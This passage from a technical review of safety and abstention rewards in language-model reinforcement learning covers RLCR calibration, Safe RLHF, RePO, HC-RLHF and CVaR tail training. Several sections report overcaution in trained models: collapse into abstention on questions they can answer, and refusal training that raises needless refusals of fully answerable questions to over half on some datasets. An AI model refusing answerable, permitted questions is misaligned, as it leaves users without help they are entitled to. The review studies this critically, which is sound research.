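| Bare refusal | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.24 | +0.125 |
| Safe overview | 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.26 | +0.125 |

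The product reward makes the safe overview more likely and both other responses less likely. It also usually gives a signal when all eight responses are safe, because they differ in helpfulness. That signal doesn't reduce a harm that never appeared in the group, though. When all eight responses break the rules, a binary safety score gives no signal, but a graded score makes the mildest violation more likely. This could help with a prompt that always produces harm, as long as the violations get milder until the policy starts to give safe responses.

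A weakness of the scoring in the table is that a dangerous answer scores only 0.1 less than a bare refusal, because no response can score below zero. If a detailed answer has a 20% chance of full marks from the grader and otherwise scores zero, its average reward is 0.2, which is higher than the refusal's 0.1. Training favors the safe overview instead only because it earns 0.6. A response with a minor violation can outscore even the overview, since one with h = 1 and s = 0.7 earns 0.7. A developer who wants harm to count as worse than a useless answer has to give harmful answers a negative score.

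### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Factual questions involve the same gamble. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else 0, a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level, and deduct points for mistakes accordingly. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −c and an abstention such as "I don't know" 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

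p − c(1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. A policy with a 60% chance of giving the right paracetamol dose would score −0.6 on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%.

Several research groups have used this rule as a training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of 1 with GRPO. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, a reward for correctness alone gives both zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. With the penalty, the abstention has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong answer −0.5. A right answer would receive a higher reward than either, so training still favors answering questions that the policy can get right.

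Training can make a policy abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that with fixed scores of +1, 0 and −1, a policy can collapse into abstention, after which the rewards within a group no longer differ and learning stops.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how this can happen even on questions that the policy answers well. Suppose c is 3 and the policy is right 90% of the time on the easier 40% of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Answering everything loses 0.84 points per question on average, while answering only the easier questions would gain 0.24. But because the policy uses many of the same parameters for all questions, early training can make it less likely to answer any of them, including the easier ones.

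The policy may then take a very long time to recover. If it answers with probability a, the training step that changes a is proportional to a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 when a is 50% to about 0.01 when a is 1%. Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the starting model, weakens by the same factor, so it can't be relied on to stop the drift. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.84 toward zero, so the training curve seems to show improvement.

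Their proofs cover a simplified model of the choice to answer and don't extend to an ordinary language model. In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. A model with 7 billion parameters eventually recovered from this state, though they trained it only once.

GRPO adds a separate problem when answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. Before division by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is +0.875 if it is right and −2.625 if it is wrong, which preserves the intended penalty of 3. But the standard deviation is also three times as large when the answer is wrong, so dividing by it gives advantages of +2.65 and −2.65. This makes the penalty effectively 1 and lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. The threshold would be 50% whatever value the developer chose for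 c. Leaving out the division restores the intended threshold but doesn't prevent the drift toward abstention.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains AI agents that search for information, varies the score for abstaining instead. Before training, the researchers estimate how often the model answers each question correctly and set a base score for abstaining on that question. They then adjust the score from batch to batch to prevent collapse. That adjustment depends on more than one response, so the reward is partly outcome-level.

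### Rewarding honest confidence

Another solution is to leave abstention out of training. The policy always answers and states its confidence, and after training the developer withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this approach because a policy that has no option to abstain during training can't learn to abstain too often. The developer can also set a different threshold for each use, such as 95% for medical doses and 50% for a pub quiz, without retraining the model.

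For this to work, the stated confidence has to be accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

r = z − (q − z)²

The second term is the *Brier score*, the squared error of the stated confidence. The reward for a right answer is 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%, while for a wrong answer it is −0.81 and −0.01, respectively.

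If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The right-hand side shows that, for any answer, the reward is highest when the policy is honest and sets q equal to p, because any other value of q subtracts from p². An honest policy therefore gets p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so it also does best to give its most likely answer.

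Each part of the reward is necessary. With the Brier score alone, an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn −0.21 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn a perfect 0. Damani and colleagues show that the correctness reward doesn't work with every scoring rule that favours honesty. The logarithmic score's penalty, for example, has no upper limit. If that score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average, which is still less than the absurd answer's 0.

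A policy is *calibrated* if, among all the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, since each one is either right or wrong, but RLCR can train for it by scoring answers one at a time. Suppose the policy can't tell ten questions apart in difficulty and gets seven right. If it states 70% confidence on all of them, its average reward is 0.49. Stating 100% gives an average of 0.40, and stating 50% gives 0.45. Because training averages over many such questions, it favours the calibrated confidence. The average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, unlike the target for the mix of biographies, and the policy that maximises this reward is calibrated.

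Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This calibration error is an outcome-level measure, and its best value is 0. The table gives results on HotpotQA and averages for six other datasets.

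| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The improvement came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The classifier did almost as well as RLCR, but it requires a second large model. On unfamiliar datasets, the error after RLCR was still 0.21, which is too large to trust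 a 95% threshold.

The same research group later extended RLCR to questions with several plausible answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list three possible diagnoses in one response, each with its own confidence. They call the reward "set-level", but this report counts it as instance-level because the whole list is one response. Each set of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when a model trained with ordinary RLCR answered three separate times. The top diagnosis was less accurate, at 43% compared with 55%.

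A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train another model to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using a penalty for errors equivalent to the one above. The changes they tried in reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement, though they trained on only 504 questions. They trained the separate model on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the separate model raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers among those shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. On the NQ-Open dataset, the separate model scored worse than abstaining from every question.

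### Refusing when the evidence is missing

Many systems search for documents and ask a language model to answer from them. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model should say so. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to do this. They made unanswerable versions of questions from the BeerQA dataset by replacing all the relevant documents with irrelevant ones. The right answer to those versions was a fixed refusal code.

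The policy received a bonus for the right answer or a correct refusal and an equal penalty for anything else. The bonus and penalty grew from 3 to 7 points during training, so that the policy could explore early. Smaller terms rewarded the required format and general writing quality. The main novelty was a relevance term, equal to a ranking model's score for how relevant the policy's reasoning was to the question minus its score for the most relevant single document. This term was meant to encourage reasoning that combined several documents.

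Averaged over four datasets, the untrained model correctly refused 62.7% of unanswerable questions. Training without the relevance term raised this to 94.6%, and training with it to 90.3%. But training also made the model refuse more questions that it had all the evidence to answer, from 9.9% before training to 35.9% without the relevance term and 28.2% with it. Accuracy on these answerable questions still improved, from 43.1% to 48.5% without the term and 54.4% with it, because the trained models answered correctly more often when they did answer.

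The scoring encourages some needless refusals. Let u be the probability that the evidence is missing and a the policy's accuracy when the evidence is present. A refusal earns the bonus with probability u, and an answer earns it with probability (1 − u)a. Ignoring the smaller terms, refusing has the higher expected reward when u is greater than a/(1 + a). For a policy that gets half of the answerable questions right, this happens when the chance of missing evidence is above one third. Penalizing needless refusals more than wrong answers would raise that threshold, but the policy would then give more unsupported answers.

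The incentive can't explain the whole increase, because needless refusals hardly rose on BeerQA, the source of the training questions. With the relevance term, they went from 7.5% to 8.8% when all the evidence was present. On StrategyQA, where the documents often leave out steps of the reasoning, they went from 9.2% to 54.6% under the same conditions, and adding irrelevant documents raised the rate to 85.6%.

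## Limiting harm on average or in every response

For the rewards described so far, the developer decides before training how much lower a harmful response should score than a useless one. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and adjust the penalty during training to meet it. The limit can apply to the average response or to every response. In practice, both kinds of limit become a penalty on single responses, and they differ mainly in that a limit on the average lets a very safe response make up for an unsafe one.

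### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained separate graders for helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A complete, well-organised answer to "How to become a serial killer" ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Workers agreed more often on the separate rankings (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for harmlessness) than on a single overall ranking (61.7%).

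The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, C. The rankings train C to give the more harmful response in a pair a higher cost, and the labels train it to give unsafe responses costs above zero and safe ones costs below zero. The rankings alone could not make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe, because they depend only on differences between costs. Adding 100 to every cost would not change how the responses rank.

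Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful policy whose every response has a cost of zero or less. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a similar reason for relaxing the rule. The relaxed version is the *expected-cost constraint*:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the training prompts and the policy's own responses, and d is the limit, often zero. The algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty with a weight λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, and trains the policy to raise the average of R − λC. It also keeps a moving average of recent costs, raising λ when the moving average is above the limit and lowering λ, though never below zero, when it is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same procedure for models that handle images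 as well as text.

At any moment in training, then, the reward R − λC depends on one response and its prompt. The average cost is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it passes the linearity test, and the algorithm needs many responses only to set λ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove a stronger result for training with a KL penalty. If some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, the best policy that meets the limit has probabilities proportional to

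π_ref(y | x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β)

where β is the KL coefficient and λ is a single number for all prompts. This is the same kind of formula that Khalifa and colleagues used for the mix of biographies. The average cost under this policy never rises as λ grows, so a developer can find the right λ by trying a value in the middle of a range, discarding the wrong half and repeating.

Dai and colleagues compared their method, Safe RLHF, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. The theorem implies that a fixed weight can be just as good at the optimum if the developer knows the right one. The adaptive multiplier removes the need to guess that weight, and may also help by changing the balance during training.

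Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and collected new rankings for each round. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful responses from the previous round's model. The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop reflects the whole process, including the new prompts and retrained graders, so the constraint accounts for only part of it.

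### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, by Peng, Guo and colleagues, gives a two-prompt example of safety compensation. A policy's responses have a cost of −10 on the first prompt and +5 on the second. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. Safe RLHF would lower λ, which weakens the penalty on the unsafe response.

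The same thing can happen on a single prompt. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a detailed harmful answer, with a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of +5, or a refusal, with a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of −10. With a KL coefficient of 1 and no penalty for harm, the formula above gives the harmful answer a probability of 88%, for an average cost of 3.2. Raising λ to about 0.087 brings the average cost to zero, which meets the limit, but the policy still gives the harmful answer two-thirds of the time because each refusal offsets two harmful answers.

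A stricter limit helps, but the right limit is hard to choose. In this example, a limit of −5 would reduce the harm rate to 1 in 3, and a limit of −9 would reduce it to 1 in 15. If the refusal had a cost of −1 instead of −10, a limit of zero would hold the harm rate to 1 in 6. The developer therefore can't convert a limit on average cost into a harm rate without knowing how far below zero the safe responses score. A cost of 1 for every harmful response and 0 for every safe one would avoid the problem, since its average is the harm rate, but it would discard the cost model's information about severity.

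Peng and colleagues tested whether safe responses compensate for unsafe ones when only the average cost is constrained. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. At the end of training with the expected-cost constraint, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few in each batch of 128 with their own method.

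### Penalising only the unsafe responses

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). In the two-prompt example, the costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5. Their average is 2.5, so the policy no longer passes. Because max(C, 0) is never negative, its average is zero only if every response the policy might give has a cost of zero or less. Requiring a zero average therefore means requiring every response to be safe.

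Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm separates the safe responses, with C ≤ 0, from the unsafe ones.
3. It updates the policy, using only helpfulness for the safe responses. For the unsafe ones, it subtracts λ times the cost term from the helpfulness term and divides the result by 1 + λ, which keeps the two groups on a similar scale.
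4. It raises λ in proportion to the batch's average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed cap.

The split in the second part is necessary because PPO trains on advantages, not on the costs themselves. If most responses to a prompt are very harmful, a moderately harmful one has a lower cost than average, so its cost advantage is negative. Applying max(·, 0) to that advantage would remove the penalty even though the response is unsafe.

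Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, RePO's λ never falls. For Alpaca-7B, it started at 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a cap of 15. If the average of max(C, 0) stayed at 5, λ would rise by 0.5 per step and reach the cap after 28 steps. The objective would then be the average of R − 15 max(C, 0), which is a fixed score for each response, so the "every response" rule needs only an instance-level penalty.

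The two penalties also treat safe responses differently. Safe RLHF's R − λC rewards a policy for lowering the cost of a refusal from −5 to −10, even if the refusal becomes less useful. RePO's penalty is the same at both costs, so only helpfulness affects how it ranks safe responses.

No language model can satisfy the rule exactly. The softmax function, the usual last step of the network, gives every token a probability above zero, so every harmful string also has a probability above zero. The average of max(C, 0) is therefore always positive, and λ would keep rising throughout training unless it were capped.

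The cap on λ determines how much harm remains. With the two responses from the earlier example and the same KL coefficient of 1, the best policy gives the harmful answer 4.7% of the time when λ is 1, and about 2 times in 10³² when λ is 15. A λ of 15 is much less effective against mild violations. If the harmful answer has a cost of 0.1 instead of 5, this λ subtracts only 1.5 from its score, and the best policy gives it 62% of the time. With a λ of 80, the cap that Peng and colleagues used for Llama3.2-3B, the best policy gives it 0.25% of the time. A higher cap makes the rule stricter near the boundary, where the cost model is also most likely to mistake a safe response for an unsafe one.

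The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. Like Safe RLHF, SACPO limits harm on average, but it learns from ranked pairs of responses without reinforcement learning.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
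| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give many unsafe responses. After Safe RLHF training, Llama3.2-3B has an average cost nearly 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model rates 23% of its responses unsafe.

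RePO has the highest share of safe responses for both models and both judges, but the cost model is not an independent judge, because Peng and colleagues used it both to train RePO and to grade the results. It was released with Safe RLHF. The 96.08% may therefore include some responses that this cost model rates as safe but another judge would not. The results for Alpaca-7B hint at such an effect, since the cost model rates Safe RLHF above SACPO and GPT-4o rates SACPO above Safe RLHF.

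GPT-4o's figures also have problems. GPT-4o mostly scored responses to other prompts, and Peng and colleagues counted a score above 5 out of 10 as safe. They told it to give higher scores to responses that follow the user's instructions, so a short refusal could lose marks for reasons unrelated to harm.

Peng and colleagues attribute the gain over Safe RLHF to the use of max(C, 0), but the comparisons also differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a model that Dai and colleagues had already published. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both versions themselves, but RePO's policy learning rate was two and a half times that of Safe RLHF. RePO probably has a real advantage, since it led by more than 20 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge, but the size of that advantage could change if both methods received the same tuning.

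### The case for keeping the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, also uses the function max(·, 0), but applies it after averaging:

maximise E[R] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0)

In the two-prompt example with a limit of zero, the average is still −2.5, so there is no penalty. The weight λ is fixed. Training raises R − λC while the average cost is above the limit, and R alone otherwise. Safe responses can still offset unsafe ones, but the effect is limited because the cost model gives scores between 0 and 1. If the limit were 0.5, a response with a cost of 0.05 could offset at most one with a cost of 0.95.

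Pandit and colleagues deliberately limit harm only on average. They argue that enforcing safety on every sample would require a constraint on the worst possible response, and that training would then be brittle because it would concentrate on the largest violation. This is a fair objection to an exact constraint, but it applies less to RePO, which averages the size of the violations over a batch and caps the penalty, so the largest violation doesn't determine the whole update.

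The cost model's errors are a better argument for limiting harm on average. RePO always penalizes a safe response that the cost model wrongly marks as unsafe. An average limit may not penalize it if the other responses keep the average low enough. In one of the examples Pandit and colleagues give, a response refused to help steal government data and called the method "dangerous and unethical", but the Safe RLHF cost model marked it as unsafe, so a per-response penalty would discourage this refusal.

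They also tested the cost model on Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. It marked only 94 as safe, while human experts judged at least 714 safe, so it wrongly flagged at least 620 safe responses as unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' tests, in which the Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.58% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. The two groups' prompts, or their versions of the models, must have differed considerably.

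Pandit and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the rankings. Five responses produce ten pairs but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. In their worked example, the training loss gives a safe response a positive cost because it is slightly less safe than another safe response. The effect should be weaker in real data, because the example assumes that every comparison pushes the cost up, whereas a comparison with an unsafe response would push it down. Their replacement learns only from labels, using 2,500 prompts and responses that people marked safe or unsafe.

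The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the policy that maximises the objective has an average cost of at most d + ε. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would lose more than R_max to the penalty and have a negative total, while a policy within the limit has no penalty and scores at least zero. With rewards up to 10 and an allowed excess of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. The theorem also allows rewards down to −R_max, but this argument needs a λ twice as large in that case.

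The theorem describes the best possible policy under the objective, and training may not reach that policy. Pandit and colleagues also chose λ by experiment, without using R_max, so they didn't establish that their trained model meets the condition. Even when the theorem applies, it limits only the average harm.

Pandit and colleagues do penalize each response separately when they select responses after training. They generate ten responses to a prompt and choose the one with the highest R − λ max(C − d, 0). By Jensen's inequality, the average of max(C − d, 0) is at least as large as max(E[C] − d, 0), so penalizing each response is more cautious than penalizing the average C. They report that this selection gave safe responses more than 90% of the time, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

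Human judges also preferred Pandit and colleagues' trained model to Safe RLHF. Over 1,172 prompts, it won 59.5% of comparisons on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. But the researchers changed the cost model and the penalty together, and they leave separating the two effects to future work. They also didn't compare their method with RePO. The results therefore don't settle whether a developer should limit average harm or penalise each unsafe response.

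### A confidence guarantee for the average

A policy can meet an average limit on its training prompts and exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to guard against this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. After training, the policy answers them, the cost model scores the m responses, and the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

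sample mean + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on δ, the accepted probability of error. If the bound is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

Suppose the limit is zero, δ is 10%, the mean cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 8. With 4,000 test responses, the bound is −0.04 and the policy passes. With 1,000 responses and the same mean, the bound is +0.12 and the policy fails, because the smaller sample leaves too much uncertainty.

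To make success more likely, HC-RLHF trains the policy under a stricter constraint: the mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must stay below the limit. This constraint is truly outcome-level because the standard deviation, unlike the average cost, fails the linearity test. Part of each response's penalty depends on the squared distance between its cost and the policy's current average. If half of a policy's responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of +5, all are 7.5 from the average, so this part penalises them equally and only the ordinary penalty on cost favours the safe responses.

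The guarantee is that the method returns a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. It depends on four conditions:

- The test responses must be independent of one another.
- The average of their costs must follow a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. For costs with known bounds, a different test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, avoids this assumption.
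- Users must send prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. New jailbreaks or changes in how people use the model would break this condition.
- The developer must not keep retraining and retesting on the same prompts until a policy passes, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

A fifth condition is that the limit, a score of zero, must separate safe responses from harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Rankings don't determine where zero lies, so even if the test shows that the average score is probably below zero, the training gives no reason to think that a response scoring below zero is safe. A developer who uses this method should first check the boundary against human labels.

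Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with a limit of zero and a δ of 10%, and no run produced a policy above the limit. With no failures in 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, just within the 10% that δ allows. Every policy also passed its final test, so the experiment includes no case of the method rejecting one.

They then trained Llama3.2-3B with stricter limits, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They ran each case only once. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties.

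The guarantee doesn't prevent safety compensation, however small δ is. A policy with costs of −10 on half of 4,000 test responses and +5 on the other half would have an upper bound of about −2.35 and pass easily, although half of its responses are unsafe. To reject such a policy, a developer needs a limit on the distribution of costs, such as a limit on the average cost of the worst few per cent of responses.

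## Training against the worst responses

To limit the worst few per cent of a policy's responses, a developer first has to grade many responses and sort them by cost. The *quantile* Q(q) is the lowest cost such that at least a share q of the responses have that cost or less. Q(0.5) is the median cost, and responses with costs above Q(0.9) are in the worst tenth.

Suppose policy A gives ten responses, nine with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 10, and policy B gives ten responses, each with a cost of 1.5. An expected-cost constraint favours A, because its average cost is 1 and B's is 1.5. But the worst tenth of responses has a cost of 10 under A and only 1.5 under B. If 1.5 represents a rude remark and 10 represents a recommendation to take a fatal dose, most developers would prefer B.

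### Measures of the tail

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction a of responses:

CVaR = (1/a) ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − a to 1

At a = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as a shrinks toward zero it approaches the cost of the worst response. B has the lower CVaR whenever a is below two-thirds. A limit on one quantile is a poor substitute because it is unaffected by costs beyond that quantile. Nine of A's ten responses have zero cost, so Q(0.9) is 0 for A and 1.5 for B, and a limit on Q(0.9) would favour A, the policy with the fatal dose.

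A *spectral risk measure* generalises CVaR by giving each quantile a weight:

∫ w(q) Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

The weights are nonnegative, average 1 and never fall as q rises, so a worse response never gets less weight than a better one. Equal weights give the mean, while a weight of 1/a on the worst fraction a of responses and zero on the rest gives CVaR. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) also lists a blend of the two, which suits a developer who worries about the worst responses but doesn't want to ignore the rest.

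The expected highest cost among k responses is a spectral measure too. A response's rank is the share of the policy's responses that it matches or exceeds in cost, so ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worst of k independent responses ranks below q only if all k do, which has probability qᵏ. The weight on quantile q is the derivative of qᵏ, which is k·q^(k−1). With eight responses, the median gets a weight of 0.06 and the 99% quantile gets 7.5.

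| Measure | Weight on quantile q | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| CVaR, worst half | 2 above 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 above 0.9 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR of the worst tenth | 0.5 up to 0.9, then 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected highest of 2 | 2q | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Expected highest of 8 | 8q⁷ | 5.7 | 1.5 |

The number of tries is often easier to choose than a tail fraction. A developer may have some idea how often people resend a prompt, but "the worst 5%" doesn't correspond to anything a user does.

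### When harm is only yes or no

These measures add little if the grader gives every harmful response a cost of 1 and every safe one a cost of 0. Suppose the harm rate p is below the tail fraction a. The worst fraction a then contains all the harmful responses, and safe ones make up the rest, so

CVaR = p/a

If the harm rate p is 1% and the tail fraction a is 5%, CVaR is p/a = 0.2. Because a is fixed, minimising p/a is the same as minimising p, the average cost. If p is above a, every response in the tail is harmful and CVaR stays at 1. Cutting the harm rate from 30% to 10% would therefore not change the CVaR of the worst 5%, so training would get no signal from that improvement.

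Every other spectral measure is similarly limited with yes-or-no costs, because it equals the total weight above 1 − p and so depends only on the harm rate p. Over a single pool of responses, it can never rank a policy with a higher harm rate as better, which the CVaR of the worst tenth did when it ranked B above A. The choice of measure can still matter if the developer calculates CVaR for each prompt and averages the results. A small reduction in harm rate then counts equally for every prompt with a rate below *a*, and doesn't count for prompts with a rate above it.

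Tail training needs scores that reflect how severe each harm is, which cost models supply only in part. A cost model that learns from rankings usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two costs is the logarithm of the odds that a rater calls the first response more harmful. A difference of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1. If raters agreed as strongly that a crude insult is worse than a polite answer as they did that a fatal dose is worse than a crude insult, the two cost differences would be equal. A developer who wants a fatal dose to dominate the tail average has to collect severity scores directly.

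### Keeping only the lowest scores

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to language models in a simple way. They called the method risk-averse RLHF. In each training step, the policy writes one continuation for each of 128 prompts, and a fixed classifier scores them. The algorithm keeps the continuations with the lowest scores and updates the policy with PPO on those alone. (Here the tail is the low end, because a high score is good.)

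The policy can't start this way. In the standard formula for the gradient of CVaR, the baseline is the score at the edge of the tail, so no response in the tail has a positive advantage. Such an update tells the policy what to avoid and nothing about what to write instead. Chaudhary and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They first fine-tuned the model on positive or non-toxic text, and they introduced the selection gradually:

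1. For the first 30 steps, the algorithm uses all 128 responses.
2. It then reduces the number kept at a steady rate.
3. For the last 5% of training, it keeps only the target fraction.

The target was the worst 40% of responses (52) in one task and the worst 20% (26) in another. In the first task, the policy trained on the target tail alone for only about ten of the run's 194 steps. Over that run, the algorithm kept an average of about 73% of the responses.

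The tasks were to finish a film review in a positive tone, to continue a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page without toxicity, and to do the same for text from the web. The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and one more used GPT-J with 6 billion. The table gives the classifier's scores for continuations of the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher scores are better.

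| Task and model | Original model | Training on all responses | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

Risk-averse training did better in every row. The GPT-2 gain on film reviews is the least certain of the three results with repeated runs, because scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between seeds. The GPT-J result comes from a single run, which used batches of eight and covered only 70% of the training data.

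This evidence is early, comes from small models, and doesn't directly concern the worst responses. Each batch contained one response per prompt, so the lowest scores came largely from the hardest prompts. The test also defined the tail by prompt, averaging the scores of responses to the worst-scoring prompts. A policy could improve on that test and still give a terrible response to one of those prompts one time in a hundred. The classifiers that scored the test also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may be specific to them.

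Training on the low scores also raised the overall average, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on web text. This is surprising because ordinary training optimizes the average. If ordinary training had already found the best policy for its goal, another method could get a higher average score only by moving further from the starting model, which the KL penalty discourages. So either the ordinary runs stopped short of their optimum or the risk-averse runs moved further. Either way, some of the benefit would come from practice on hard examples, and a developer could get that part without using a risk measure. On film reviews, shrinking the tail from 40% to 20% raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76. It also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, so the model predicted ordinary positive reviews slightly less well.

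### What a small tail costs

Chaudhary and colleagues could keep 26 responses from a batch of 128 because their tail was wide, at about 20%. With a 5% tail, keeping about 26 takes a batch of 512. The policy has to write the other 486 responses and the grader has to score them, but they are used only to find the edge of the tail. Keeping 512 responses in a 5% tail would take a batch of 10,240. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* names sample efficiency as a central challenge for CVaR training.

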